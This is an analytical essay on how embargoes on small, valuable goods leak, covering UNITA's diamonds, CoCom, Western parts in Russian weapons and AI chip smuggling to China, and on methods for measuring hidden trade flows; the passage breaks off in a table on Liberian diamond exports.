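# Leakage from embargoes on small, valuable goods: diamonds, Cold War technology, Russian weapons parts and AI chips

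## How states try to deny small valuable goods, and how the goods get through

An export control bars the sale of a good to certain buyers, places or uses without a government licence. An embargo bans trade in a good with a country or group, and a state may refuse to sell to the target or to buy from it. States have used both against rivals and armed groups, often to restrict dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary of its own rules, lists nuclear materials, electronics, computers, lasers and aerospace parts, among others. A hospital or a phone company may have legitimate uses for several of these, so a government can rarely stop the trade altogether. It has to let many buyers have the good while keeping it from a few, and some of it leaks, meaning that it reaches those the government wanted to exclude.

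How easily a good leaks depends considerably on its value density, the price per kilogram, which roughly indicates how easy it is to hide and carry. In the 1990s the UN Security Council forbade the sale of fuel to UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, and later forbade the purchase of UNITA's diamonds. According to the Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), UNITA packed its diamonds into parcels reportedly worth $4 million to $5 million, which an envoy could carry to a buyer abroad. Diesel came by air in loads of 18,000 to 20,000 litres, and even at five dollars a litre a full plane would have held only about $100,000 worth. The panel found that UNITA was still selling diamonds while its vehicles ran short of fuel in battle. Weight surely explains some of this difference, though an army also burns its fuel and has to keep finding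 more.

### One item, from the factory to the forbidden user

Suppose an American firm makes a circuit board the size of a paperback, worth as much as a new car, that works equally well in a hospital scanner and in a radar. The United States requires a licence to sell the boards to one hostile country, where a radar factory wants fifty of them.

The maker knows the product better than anyone. It knows how many boards a scanner needs and which customers build scanners, so it could spot an absurd order at once. It also carries the first legal duties. Under the EU's rules, an exporter who seeks authorisation must tell the authorities the end user, the destination and the end use, and must keep records for five years. But this maker sells most of its boards in bulk to a distributor, so it mostly sees the distributor rather than the end users. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip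 Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up, and they partly blame the law. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can impose civil penalties without proving that the firm knew, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A firm that would rather not know where its chips go therefore has little reason to check carefully.

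Much of the useful evidence of diversion appears when the distributor deals with the first buyer. A booklet from BIS (2012) lists warning signs, such as a customer who offers cash for something very expensive, declines the usual installation and training, names a freight company as the final destination, or orders sophisticated computers for a small bakery. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS added signs specific to AI chips: the customer bought none before the controls began in October 2022, its address is a house, or the data centre that will supposedly hold the servers cannot confirm that it has the power and cooling to run them. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks* (2024) describes several kinds of letter in which BIS warns companies about particular parties beyond those on its public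 lists.

These checks do stop orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors allege that three partners invented buyers in Thailand to get Nvidia servers into China. One company's compliance controls stopped the first order, and the partners' next order also failed. Other buyers succeed by persisting. A company told BIS, for the 2012 booklet, that a buyer turned away by one branch will often try the others until one agrees.

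If the distributor agrees to the sale, the first buyer may be a real firm that buys the boards lawfully and then sells some of them to the radar factory. This is diversion: sending a good on to a forbidden party after a legal sale to someone else. The first buyer may also be a front company, a firm that exists only to hide the real buyer. Either way, the people inside the firm know where the boards are going and have no reason to say so. Outsiders see only a signed end-user certificate, which states who will use the good and for what. In the Angolan case, the certificate could be genuine but its contents false. The UN panel found that President Mobutu of Zaire supplied Zairian certificates for weapons that were going to UNITA, in return for diamonds and cash, and it judged the certificate system in many countries "wholly inadequate". An official could visit the first buyer and count the boards,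 but there are few such officials. In mid-2025, by Grunewald and Fist's account, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Congress has since voted more money and posts.

A broker then arranges the onward deal, sometimes without ever touching the goods, and a freight forwarder moves them. The forwarder sees the route, the packaging and the name on the delivery slip, and can notice an odd detour, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a circuit board suits its supposed user. Smugglers at this stage usually rely on transshipment, moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. Most transshipment is innocent. Customs officials use the word for cargo that a carrier unloads in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone and then sends on without clearing customs, and BIS counts an American export that changes ships in Britain on its way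 to France as an export to France. The same arrangement helps smugglers because the boards spend time in a country where nobody has to declare them.

Customs officers have the clearest power to open shipments at the border, but they are poorly placed to know what is inside. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, written by an American expert panel in the late 1980s, attributes this to the volume of trade, the shortage of inspectors, and mislabelled equipment that only a technical specialist would recognise. Officers were also reluctant to open bonded shipments without strong evidence of wrongdoing. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they simply relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist.

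Once the boards reach the radar factory, almost nobody outside can see them, though intelligence services may hear something. In Ukraine, soldiers collect the wreckage of Russian weapons, and investigators can read the markings on the parts. No similar evidence comes out of China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate.

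Private sellers therefore have the best information along this chain, while the officials who can seize goods see very little. The National Academies panel concluded that cooperation between government and business was perhaps the most important way to reduce diversion. Nearly forty years later, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) still found enforcement gaps at resellers and distributors and called for stronger checks on intermediaries. To make the middle of the chain less anonymous, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved carriers, who would report to BIS.

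### Bans on selling and bans on buying

The circuit board is under a supply-side embargo, which keeps a good from a buyer. A demand-side embargo keeps a seller's good off the market, usually to deprive the seller of money. The Security Council's diamond ban was a demand-side embargo. It required UN members to stop imports of any Angolan diamond that lacked a certificate of origin from the Angolan government.

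Embargoes on buying, such as those on rebel diamonds, are evaded through similar intermediaries, but the goods start with a rebel army selling rough stones instead of a manufacturer. A broker finds a buyer, a friendly government provides a safe place to meet (Burkina Faso was a common choice), and a dealer in Antwerp decides how closely to check a stranger's paperwork. The sellers lie about where the goods have been, whereas people evading an embargo on selling lie about where the goods are going.

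Embargoes on buyers and embargoes on sellers leak for similar reasons. Both leave a large legal trade in goods that look identical to the forbidden ones, which makes smuggling easier to hide. Both depend on third countries that may not care about the embargo or may profit from breaking it. The National Academies panel noted that many states outside the Western control system either did not acknowledge or did not enforce its limits on re-export. Both also create a profit for middlemen, because a forbidden buyer will pay extra and a forbidden seller will accept less. In Angola, UNITA was accepting less even before the diamond ban, when it was under an arms embargo and paid for weapons in diamonds. One arms dealer sometimes took the parcels to Antwerp and came back with a lower figure, claiming that it was all he could get, and UNITA was poorly placed to look for a better offer.

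The results of demand-side and supply-side embargoes have to be judged differently. A demand-side embargo is meant to reduce the seller's revenue, so a diamond that reaches the market at half price does roughly half the damage. With a supply-side embargo, the damage comes from how the buyer uses the good, and a radar works just as well if its circuit board was overpriced.

### Four episodes

In June 1998 the UN Security Council banned the purchase of diamonds from UNITA or from the territory it held. UNITA had rejected the result of Angola's 1992 election, gone back to war and then failed to carry out the 1994 peace agreement. Diamonds paid for its fighting, and the Council said it wanted to limit UNITA's ability to fight and reach a political settlement.

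The longest of the four episodes involved CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies controlled strategic exports to the communist bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its lists covered dual-use technology such as computers and microelectronics, to keep Western equipment from strengthening Soviet forces. The Soviet Union responded with a large state programme of espionage, diversion and legal purchase. Export controls apply mainly to diversion and legal purchase, because stealing secrets does not involve a licence application.

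After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States immediately moved to keep both advanced and everyday chips out of Russia and Belarus, and a coalition of allied governments imposed its own controls. The aim was to deprive Russian arms factories of Western parts, many of them cheap components also used in cars and household electronics. The coalition later listed 50 types of goods that it considers most important to Russian weapons, called the "common high priority items". In October 2023, BIS advised exporters selling these goods to buyers outside the coalition to get signed certificates from them, according to Reed Smith's *New BIS Best Practice For Preventing Diversion To Russia* (2023).

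The AI chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the machines that make them, citing military modernisation, nuclear weapons development and surveillance. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The latest change, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for companies with American headquarters. The 2026 rule also covers data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese firms over a network, which lets those firms use the chips without importing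 them.

### What a control can achieve short of a complete stop

The National Academies panel thought an absolute embargo was impossible for any technology except that contained in very expensive items that exist in small quantities, such as supercomputers. Controls on other technology can still reduce the volume of trade, raise prices, cause delays, or leave the target with worse goods.

People usually judge an embargo by how much it reduces the volume of goods reaching the target, and the proper comparison is with what the target would have bought without the control. A cut in fuel supplies hurt UNITA, for example. One of its former generals told the UN panel that by January 1999 it had less than 100,000 litres in stock, and that its leader, Jonas Savimbi, personally approved every withdrawal. Volume can mislead, though. The National Academies panel argued that the leak of a few units of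 most products has little military importance, because copying a device depends on having the industry to make it. It made an exception for keystone equipment, machines that make many other products. A few of those machines may be worth more than a large stock of the goods they make.

The price premium is how much more the target pays than a legal buyer does. A high premium is a mixed sign of success because it drains the target's budget but also attracts smugglers. For AI chips in 2024, the premium seems to have been small. Grunewald and Fist, drawing on press reports, found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. This is slightly at odds with the view of a supply-chain investigator, quoted by Gerut, that "the money is just too good". Both can be true if the orders are big enough, since a 5% premium on a $100 million order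 is $5 million.

An embargo can delay a single order or hold back a whole industry. Buyers of smuggled AI chips in 2024 waited a matter of weeks, too short to be a serious obstacle. The National Academies panel put the Soviet Union about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology, with no sign of catching up. CoCom does not account for all of that gap. The panel also described a rigid and secretive research system that struggled to turn ideas into products, and suggested that dependence on generally outdated Western equipment may have widened the gap.

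Buyers can get worse goods because a firm designs a weaker product to stay within the rules. Nvidia did this for China with its H20 chip, which the US government then restricted as well in April 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Smuggling can also leave buyers worse off, because the machine arrives without its maker's help. Nvidia says that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that, as these grow larger and more complex, diversion is "a recipe for failure". Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and a buyer with good engineers may manage without support, though paying them adds to the cost.

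## How a hidden flow is measured

A leakage rate is a leaked quantity divided by another quantity over a stated period. The leaked quantity is hard to estimate because the people who know it are hiding it. The denominator is usually easier to find, but there are several to choose from, and the choice can change the rate more than any counting error.

### One leak, five rates

A hypothetical sensor works equally well in traffic lights and missiles. The world's factories make 2 million a year, and a group of states has banned sales to one country. That country bought 20,000 a year before the ban. It has since begun to rearm, and without the ban it would have bought 50,000 this year. Smugglers send 12,500, customs officers seize 2,500 of those, and 10,000 arrive. The country makes another 15,000 itself and has no legal imports.

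| Denominator | Formula | Rate this year |
|---|---|---|
| The target's total supply | leaked ÷ (leaked + legal imports + home production) | 10,000 ÷ 25,000 = 40% |
| Counterfactual demand | leaked ÷ what the target would have bought without the control | 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20% |
| Pre-control trade | leaked ÷ what the target bought in a year before the control | 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50% |
| World production | leaked ÷ everything the world's factories made | 10,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5% |
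| Attempts | leaked ÷ (leaked + stopped on the way) | 10,000 ÷ 12,500 = 80% |

A minister defending the ban can truthfully say that one sensor in 200 leaks, and a critic can truthfully say that four in five smuggled sensors get through. The critic's figure measures how often smuggled sensors get past customs officers. It leaves out the sales that law-abiding firms refused to make, and those refusals may be most of what the ban achieved. The minister's figure explains why the leak is hard to spot in the makers' accounts, where half a percent is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales, but it doesn't show how many missiles the embargoed country can build.

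The smuggled share of total supply shows how much the country would lose if smuggling stopped tomorrow. The share can also rise because a control is working. If the home factories had to close because they couldn't import machines, the country's supply would fall from 25,000 sensors to 10,000, and smuggled sensors would make up 100% of it.

Counterfactual demand comes closest to the purpose of a control on sales, but nobody can observe it. Analysts often use pre-control trade instead, because statistics offices have already published it. This is misleading when the target's needs change, as they did in the example, or when the target expects the control and stocks up. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Russia's imports of the most sensitive electronics from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that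 December, two months before the invasion. A baseline that relies on such months makes any later leak look smaller than it is.

Economists can do somewhat better with a method called difference-in-differences. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, compared how Russian imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned products changed after the invasion, using the unsanctioned products to estimate what would have happened without sanctions. By this method, total imports of sanctioned products were down 27% through 2023, including goods that came by new routes. The method overstates the fall if Russian buyers who could not get a sanctioned machine bought an unsanctioned one instead, because the sanctions then raised imports in the comparison group.

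### Comparing records that ought to agree

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice in customs records, as an export in one country's and an import in the other's. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this to study importers who evaded Chinese taxes. For each of 1,663 products in 1998, they compared the value of exports to China recorded by Hong Kong with the value of imports from Hong Kong recorded by China. Their "evasion gap" is the logarithm of the first value minus the logarithm of the second. The gap is zero if everyone reports honestly and positive if importers under-declare.

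They then compared the gaps with the tax on each product and found that the gap widened by about 3% for every extra percentage point of tax. Part of the evasion involved declaring a heavily taxed product as a similar, lightly taxed one. In 1996, for example, China taxed similar pieces of furniture at very different rates, and the average gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed pieces than for the least taxed. After China made furniture rates uniform in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%.

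Fisman and Wei point out that the average gap cannot be used to measure how much importers hid, which is a serious limitation of the method. Across all products, the average gap was negative, meaning that China recorded more goods arriving from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded sending. The likely reason is that Chinese customs counted some goods that only passed through Hong Kong, such as Taiwanese exports, as Hong Kong's own. The link between the gap and tax rates is still valid, because a Taiwanese shipment was taxed the same whether or not it was misfiled, so officials had no reason to misfile more often when the tax was high.

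The method has a further problem when applied to embargoes. Fisman and Wei could rely on Hong Kong's export records, because exporters there gained nothing by lying about Chinese taxes. But a chip smuggler may declare a shipment for Malaysia, land it there, and then send it on off the books. The two countries' records agree, so comparing them misses the leak. The comparison can also show a large gap where no goods have leaked. In 2000 Belgium recorded $355 million of rough diamond exports to the United States, while the United States recorded $192 million of imports from Belgium, according to *International Trade* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

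One way to measure a hidden flow is to look for unusual changes in third countries' trade. In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Bohmelt (2021) found that arms imports rise systematically in the neighbours of states at war and under embargo. This is consistent with exporters sending weapons to those neighbours to be carried across the border, but also, to some extent, with the neighbours arming themselves because they fear the war.

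For mined goods, another check is whether a country exports more than its mines produce. GAO estimated each African producer's exports by adding up what all other countries recorded importing from it, then compared the total with estimates of mine output. Liberia mined about $27 million of diamonds in 2000 and exported about $102 million, so nearly three-quarters of its exports must have come from elsewhere or from a stockpile. Neighboring Sierra Leone mined $87.5 million and exported $14 million. Its $73 million shortfall almost exactly matches Liberia's $75 million excess, which strongly suggests that the stones crossed the border.

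Many surely did, but the match probably owes more to chance than it appears to. Guinea, which borders both countries, had an unexplained surplus of $60 million in the same year. Namibia, which GAO did not associate with conflict diamonds, had the largest surplus, $290 million, perhaps partly because its trade figure came from a different source. GAO listed several innocent causes for such gaps. Dealers send stones abroad on consignment, sell old stock, or value the same parcel differently at each end, and customs forms often name the last country a stone passed through instead of the one where it was mined.

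The mine figures are also estimates, and in rebel territory they are often guesses based on what an area used to produce. GAO reported that estimates of the conflict share ran from about 3% to 15% of the rough diamond trade by value, and that some in the industry thought the higher figure included ordinary smuggling. The share also depends on whether it is measured against exports or production. Rough stones change hands so often that world exports were worth three times world production, so a flow equal to 4% of exports would equal 12% of production.

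### Scaling up from known cases

Investigators and reporters uncover some smuggling, and an analyst can try to work back from what they found to the whole. The calculation is short:

total leak = known cases × accuracy ÷ detection rate

Accuracy is the share of the alleged quantity that reached the forbidden buyer. Some allegations are false, and some shipments never arrive. The detection rate is the share of the real leak that is ever discovered. If court cases and press reports describe 100,000 smuggled chips and accuracy is 80%, then 80,000 of those chips reached the forbidden buyer.

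| Detection rate | Calculation | Total leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 ÷ 0.10 | 800,000 |
| 25% | 80,000 ÷ 0.25 | 320,000 |
| 80% | 80,000 ÷ 0.80 | 100,000 |

The total changes eightfold across the three rows, even though the evidence is identical in each. Accuracy matters much less. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which applies this kind of scaling to AI chips, gives a plausible range for accuracy of 61% to 94%, enough to change a total by about half.

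The estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate, and there is no good way to measure that for smuggling. Tax authorities can measure theirs. Fisman and Wei describe an American programme that intensively audited a random sample of tax returns and compared what people had declared with what the auditors decided was true. Nobody audits a random sample of the world's chip shipments this way. Epoch AI settled on a median detection rate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argued that detection should be easier than for drugs, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. That argument is reasonable, but it applies only if somebody catches the offender.

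Using a single detection rate also assumes that a student with six chips in a suitcase is as easy to find as a company that moves thousands of servers. Large operations involve more staff, more paperwork and more people with a grudge, so they probably come to light more often. If the known cases are mostly large rings, an analyst who divides them by a rate suited to small smugglers will estimate several times too many large rings. But prosecutors may take years to bring a case, so known cases understate smuggling in the most recent period. And if a government hires more investigators, known cases go up, and an analyst who keeps the detection rate fixed will mistake the extra enforcement for a rise in smuggling.

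### Counting sellers

Analysts can also estimate a leak from the market where smuggled goods are sold. They multiply the number of sellers by the average quantity each sells in a year, then divide by the share of the leak that goes through such sellers. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned AI chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of loose cards. This implied that roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips were on offer in December 2024, though they warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

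That figure is the stock on one date, so estimating a year's leakage also requires knowing how often sellers sell their whole stock. If they do so four times a year, 100,000 chips on offer means 400,000 sold. The true number is lower if two brokers advertise the same crate, or if a seller lists chips he hopes to find once he has a customer. The average is also unreliable, because one dealer in thousands of chips outweighs dozens who handle a few each, and a search may easily miss him or count him twice.

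Buyers who arrange their own imports never advertise, so a count of sellers leaves them out. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through middlemen and scaled up its seller-based estimate to include the rest. It also made an estimate from the export side, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and arrive somewhere. The two estimates were fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if they were independent, because both used several of the same press reports.

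### Evidence from the buyer

The buyer often keeps the best records of a hidden trade. A state that buys banned goods has to decide what to order, pay for it and send it to the right factory, and its officials write all this down. During the Cold War, some Soviet records of this kind reached Western governments. The importing country's customs files can also reveal the trade, because importers often have no reason to hide goods from their own government when those goods are legal at home. Russian customs records, for example, include shipments missing from the published statistics of Russia's trading partners, although the copies available to researchers have been incomplete since 2023.

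Internal records have their own biases. A purchasing agency that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate what it obtained and how much that saved. The files cover only what that agency handled, and outsiders usually get them through leaks, which may be selective. An importer who obeys the embargo may still cheat on the tax, as with Fisman and Wei's mislabelled furniture.

Evidence from captured equipment is harder to dispute. Investigators open a downed drone or missile, photograph the parts, and read the maker's name, the part number and often a code for the date of manufacture. They can then ask the maker who bought that batch and trace it from there. A part made after the control began is strong evidence of a leak, but an older one might have been in storage since before then.

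Markings can also be false. FREE Network's *Torbjörn Becker on Sanctions Evasion Through Third Countries* (2025) describes a dispute over ball bearings marked "SKF", the name of a Swedish manufacturer, in Russian drones shot down in Ukraine. The newspaper Aftonbladet traced the bearings to SKF's Chinese factory, but SKF said they were counterfeits. They are leaked SKF goods only if the newspaper is right, and the marking alone can't settle that.

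Even when every marking is genuine, the number of foreign parts in a weapon reflects its design, not the leakage rate. Suppose each drone needs 50 foreign parts, and a control cuts a factory's supply from 50,000 parts a year to 10,000. The factory can now build only 200 drones a year instead of 1,000, but each captured drone will still contain 50 foreign parts, and the 800 that were never built leave no wreckage. To estimate a leakage rate, an investigator would also need to know how many weapons the factory built, how many parts came from old stock, and how many parts the factory would have bought without the control. Western parts can therefore keep turning up in Russian weapons even as Russia imports far fewer of them. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of such goods had fallen by more than half in value.

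### Share prices of arms makers

In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) tried to use share prices to find out which arms makers were breaking UN embargoes. They reasoned that when fighting gets worse in a country under embargo, a law-abiding arms maker loses out because the embargo will last longer and delay legal sales. A company that is secretly selling there gains, because its customers need more weapons. If some investors know about the secret sales, the company's share price should rise on bad news from the war.

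They studied eight countries that were under UN arms embargo at some time between 1990 and 2005, among them Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Using counts of newswire stories and the history of the conflicts, they picked 18 surprising events that made a war suddenly better or worse. They then measured how the shares of 153 arms makers moved over the three days around each event, beyond what the wider market would explain. They had no direct information on which companies were breaking embargoes, so they sorted the companies by how corrupt their home countries were, assuming that a firm in a corrupt country risks less by breaking one.

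When a war got worse, shares of companies from low-corruption countries fell by 0.4 percentage points, and shares of companies from high-corruption countries rose by more than 1%. The pattern held in 13 of the 18 events and was stronger for small companies, where a secret contract would be a larger part of the business. As expected if secret sales were the explanation, the pattern did not appear on other days in the 200 before and after the events, in other industries, or for events in the same countries when no embargo was in force. The fall in shares of companies from low-corruption countries suggests that the embargoes were reducing their sales, and so were at least partly working.

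DellaVigna and La Ferrara also looked for individual companies whose shares moved suspiciously several times in the same war, and found 23 such chains of suspicious moves, involving 19 companies. With 153 companies and 18 events, a few chains could easily arise by luck, so they presented the chains as a way to choose targets for investigation, not as proof of guilt.

The study does not measure how many weapons leaked. With a model of the arms market added, the share movements implied illegal profits of $1 million to $3 million a year for a typical company, but converting that into a number of rifles would require knowing the profit on each. The method also assumes that investors are well informed, which the study could not test. It cannot distinguish a company that ships to a war zone from one that sells to a broker who does. It would probably detect nothing at a giant chipmaker, whose smuggled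 goods may be a tiny part of its sales.

### What the price premium reveals

A price premium of 100% means that the target pays double what a legal buyer pays. The premium helps to show how tight a control is because smugglers compete. If evasion is easy, more smugglers enter the market until the premium barely covers the cost of a longer route and a few false documents. If evasion is hard, few people can do it, their costs and risks are high, and buyers bid against each other for whatever arrives. So a thriving market with almost no premium suggests that the control does little to restrict supply, and this was roughly the situation for AI chips in 2024.

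The size of a price premium depends on which legal buyer the analyst uses for comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for the coalition's common high priority items than China's other customers paid. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war. Both figures are correct, since the first covers only Chinese prices and the second compares what Russia pays all its suppliers with what everyone else pays. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on method. For AI chips, Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers could resell at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. The premium might be much smaller when measured against what an ordinary legal buyer in the United States paid.

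A premium can also have causes unrelated to smuggling. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, before the coalition's controls. A seller who knows the buyer has no other supplier can raise the price without any extra risk or cost. A richer or more desperate buyer pays more for the same quantity. A premium can also stay low under very tight controls if the target country has a decent domestic substitute and refuses to pay much for the embargoed good.

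Looking at price and quantity together helps separate these cases. If both rise, the target probably just wants more. If the price rises while the quantity falls, supply has become tighter. According to Fortune (2025), reporting on research by the Bank of Finland, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so each bearing cost about twice as much. Judging by the dollar total alone, Russia would have seemed to be getting far more bearings. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) read such price rises as strong evidence that the sanctions had limited Russia's access. For bearings that seems right, since a country at war presumably wanted more of them. Some of the increase may still reflect a change in quality, because a Russian firm that switches to better bearings pays more for each one even without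 sanctions.

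## Diamonds: mixing banned stones with legal ones

A rough diamond has no name or number on it, unlike a ball bearing from a drone, which carries a maker's name. An expert who knows one mine well may recognise a parcel that came straight from it, but once a dealer mixes stones from several mines, hardly anyone can tell where each came from, according to GAO. Many African diamonds also lie in riverbeds, and one river can run through rebel territory, government territory and a neighbouring country, leaving similar stones in all three. Cutting and polishing then remove any remaining evidence of origin.

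Customs officers therefore depend on documents. On 31 December 2001, inspectors at Baltimore-Washington airport found documents in a traveller's luggage that made them suspect he had diamonds. When they asked, he took a package out of his pocket, and they seized 37 stones because he had no certificate from Sierra Leone.

A banned stone is easy to sell once it appears to have a legal origin. The simplest method is to carry it over a border and sell it among the neighbouring country's own diamonds. Sellers can also use false papers. In the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000), a panel of experts on Sierra Leone describes six diamonds that a London dealer had on approval from Antwerp, at an asking price of $1 million. Their papers were in order and gave South Africa as the origin, but the dealer and his colleagues were fairly sure the stones came from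 Namibia. In South Africa, the panel examined a Zambian export certificate that anyone with a laptop and a rubber stamp could have made in five minutes.

Ordinary trade also hides where diamonds come from. In 1999, British customs recorded Switzerland as the country of origin for 41% of Britain's unsorted rough diamond imports by value. Switzerland has no diamond mines, and its own statistics showed almost no rough diamond imports. The stones had passed through tax-free warehouses at Zurich and Geneva airports, where traders could open parcels, mix them and write new invoices, and where Swiss officials kept no statistics. Stones that went back to Switzerland after sorting in London were listed as British in Swiss records, then were recorded as Swiss again when they reached Israel. India pointed out that it bought 80% of its rough diamonds from Belgium and almost none directly from Africa,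 but those figures didn't show where the stones were mined.

Rebels could also hide their diamonds among those of other smugglers. De Beers, which then controlled about 65% of the world's rough diamonds, estimated that conflict diamonds were worth $255 million in 1999, less than 4% of world production. A trade consultant put all illicit diamonds, including stolen and untaxed ones, at about 20% of the trade, a figure the industry widely accepted. The panel noted that if all of De Beers' stones were clean, as the company maintained, then 57% of everyone else's must have been illicit. Either the 20% was too high or De Beers was handling some illicit stones. In any case, the illicit trade was probably several times larger than the rebel trade, and many of the same dealers handled both.

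### Angola: an embargo and a lost war

The Security Council's 1998 ban on uncertified Angolan diamonds applied to every smuggler, not only to UNITA. In October 2001 UN monitors reported that smugglers were still taking $1 million to $1.2 million of diamonds out of the country each day, according to Angola Peace Monitor (2001), a newsletter from a British campaign group. That is $350 million to $420 million a year, or about 5% of the value of the world's rough diamond supply in 2000. Mail & Guardian's *UNITA gem traders go underground* (2001) puts Angola's own output at $1.1 billion or more in 2000, so the smuggled diamonds were equal to at most 32% to 38% of it.

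The daily figure came from the chief executive of ASCorp, the only company that could legally buy most Angolan diamonds. Every smuggled stone was a lost purchase for ASCorp, so he had some reason to estimate high. Africa Action's *Angola* (2001) records that six months earlier the same monitors had passed on an industry estimate of $250 million for 2000, which would be about 23% of Angolan output.

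JCK's *5% of the world diamond supply is smuggled out of Angola* quotes the monitors' view that UNITA probably sold 25% to 30% of the smuggled stones, though they admitted that "this cannot be proved". UNITA's smuggled stones would therefore have been about 1.25% to 1.5% of world supply, worth roughly $100 million a year. This matches the monitors' separate estimate that UNITA earned at least $100 million in 2000, though the two figures may not be independent. If total smuggling was only $250 million, $100 million would be 40% of it. The 25% to 30% estimate also leaves out sales from UNITA's stockpile, which outsiders could not value.

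UNITA's income was much lower by then. The figures for 1996 and 1997 below come from the UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) and cover everything UNITA's mines produced, including its business partners' share. The figures for later years are minimum estimates of what UNITA sold.

| Year | UNITA's diamonds | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
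| 1996 | $800 million of Angola's $1.2 billion output | UNITA held the rich Cuango Valley |
| 1997 | $600 million of $960 million | UNITA left the valley late in the year |
| 1999 | at least $300 million in sales | First full year of the ban; government offensive from September |
| 2000 | at least $100 million in sales | UNITA was fighting as a guerrilla force |

The monitors attributed the fall from $300 million to $100 million to UNITA's reduced capacity to mine, not to the ban. Digging diamonds by hand takes many people, and in early 1996 UNITA had about 100,000 miners, with a soldier guarding each group. It could not control a workforce of that size while hiding in the bush. In the 1999 offensive, UNITA also lost mines around Mungo, Nharea and the Kwanza River, heavy mining equipment, and the town of Andulo, where it had sold its stones. The Cuango mines, its richest, had stopped producing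 for it six to nine months before the ban began.

Angola's other smugglers were under the same ban but had lost no territory, and their trade grew in 2000. If the ban had made uncertified Angolan stones hard to sell, their trade should have shrunk too. The comparison is rough, because ASCorp's monopoly began that year and gave independent dealers a new reason to smuggle. But the record of seizures also suggests that the ban stopped few stones. The monitors knew of no illicit Angolan parcel that any state had intercepted, apart from one suspect parcel in Belgium. As a share of attempts, leakage was close to 100%.

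The stones mostly bypassed the places where anyone might look for them. The UN Security Council's monitors described a system in which UNITA sold to a small trader who bought diamonds from several African countries and secretly worked for a larger cutting firm. The stones went from the trader to the firm through tax havens, and by the time they arrived their origin could no longer be traced. UNITA also sold in South Africa, where its stones from the Mavinga region reportedly looked just like Namibian ones.

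The diamond ban pushed UNITA's trade further underground and made it look for new routes, and travel restrictions on its officials left its network short of cash. The older fuel embargo may have reduced UNITA's diamond income more than the diamond ban did, if fuel shortages helped the government capture the mines. By 2001 UNITA was allegedly offering pilots up to $100,000 per fuel delivery.

### Sierra Leone's stones and Liberia's name

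In Sierra Leone, the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) started a war in 1991 and later seized the country's best diamond fields. Estimates of its diamond income ran from $25 million to $125 million a year, and De Beers suggested $70 million for 1999. The UN Security Council's panel on Sierra Leone showed how much these estimates depended on guesswork. If the rebels mined an eighth of the country's output in its best year, they had 250,000 carats, worth more than $50 million. If they mined half of its official exports in the early 1990s, they had 100,000 carats, worth about $20 million. Supporters of higher estimates pointed out that the RUF had supported at least 3,500 fighters for several years.

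Most of these diamonds left through Liberia. RUF commanders and trusted couriers carried them to the capital, Monrovia, and the panel concluded that this could not happen without the involvement of senior Liberian officials. The diamonds were so small that a courier could lose a valuable parcel, or claim to have lost it. One commander, sent to Liberia with a parcel of diamonds to pay for military equipment, claimed to have dropped it in the mud.

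To find out how such stones entered the legal trade, the panel compared the diamonds Belgium recorded as coming from West African countries with what those countries could produce or had officially exported.

| Country | Period | Mine capacity or official exports | Belgium's recorded imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 1995–99 | at most 750,000 carats mined | 33.6 million carats |
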